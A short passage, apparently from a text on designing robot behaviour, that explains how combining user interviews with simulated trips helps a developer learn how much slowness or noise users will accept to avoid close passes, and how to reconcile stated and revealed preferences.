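The assumptions are easier to satisfy when the two methods are combined. Asking users what worries them takes little effort, and the developer can learn from the answer that nearness to people matters before anyone builds a simulator. Simulated trips can then measure how much slowness or noise the user would accept to avoid it, which is hard to put into words. If the user says that close passes are unacceptable but keeps choosing D in simulation, either the simulation omits something or the statement was too strong. The developer should find out which before the robot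 makes the turn.
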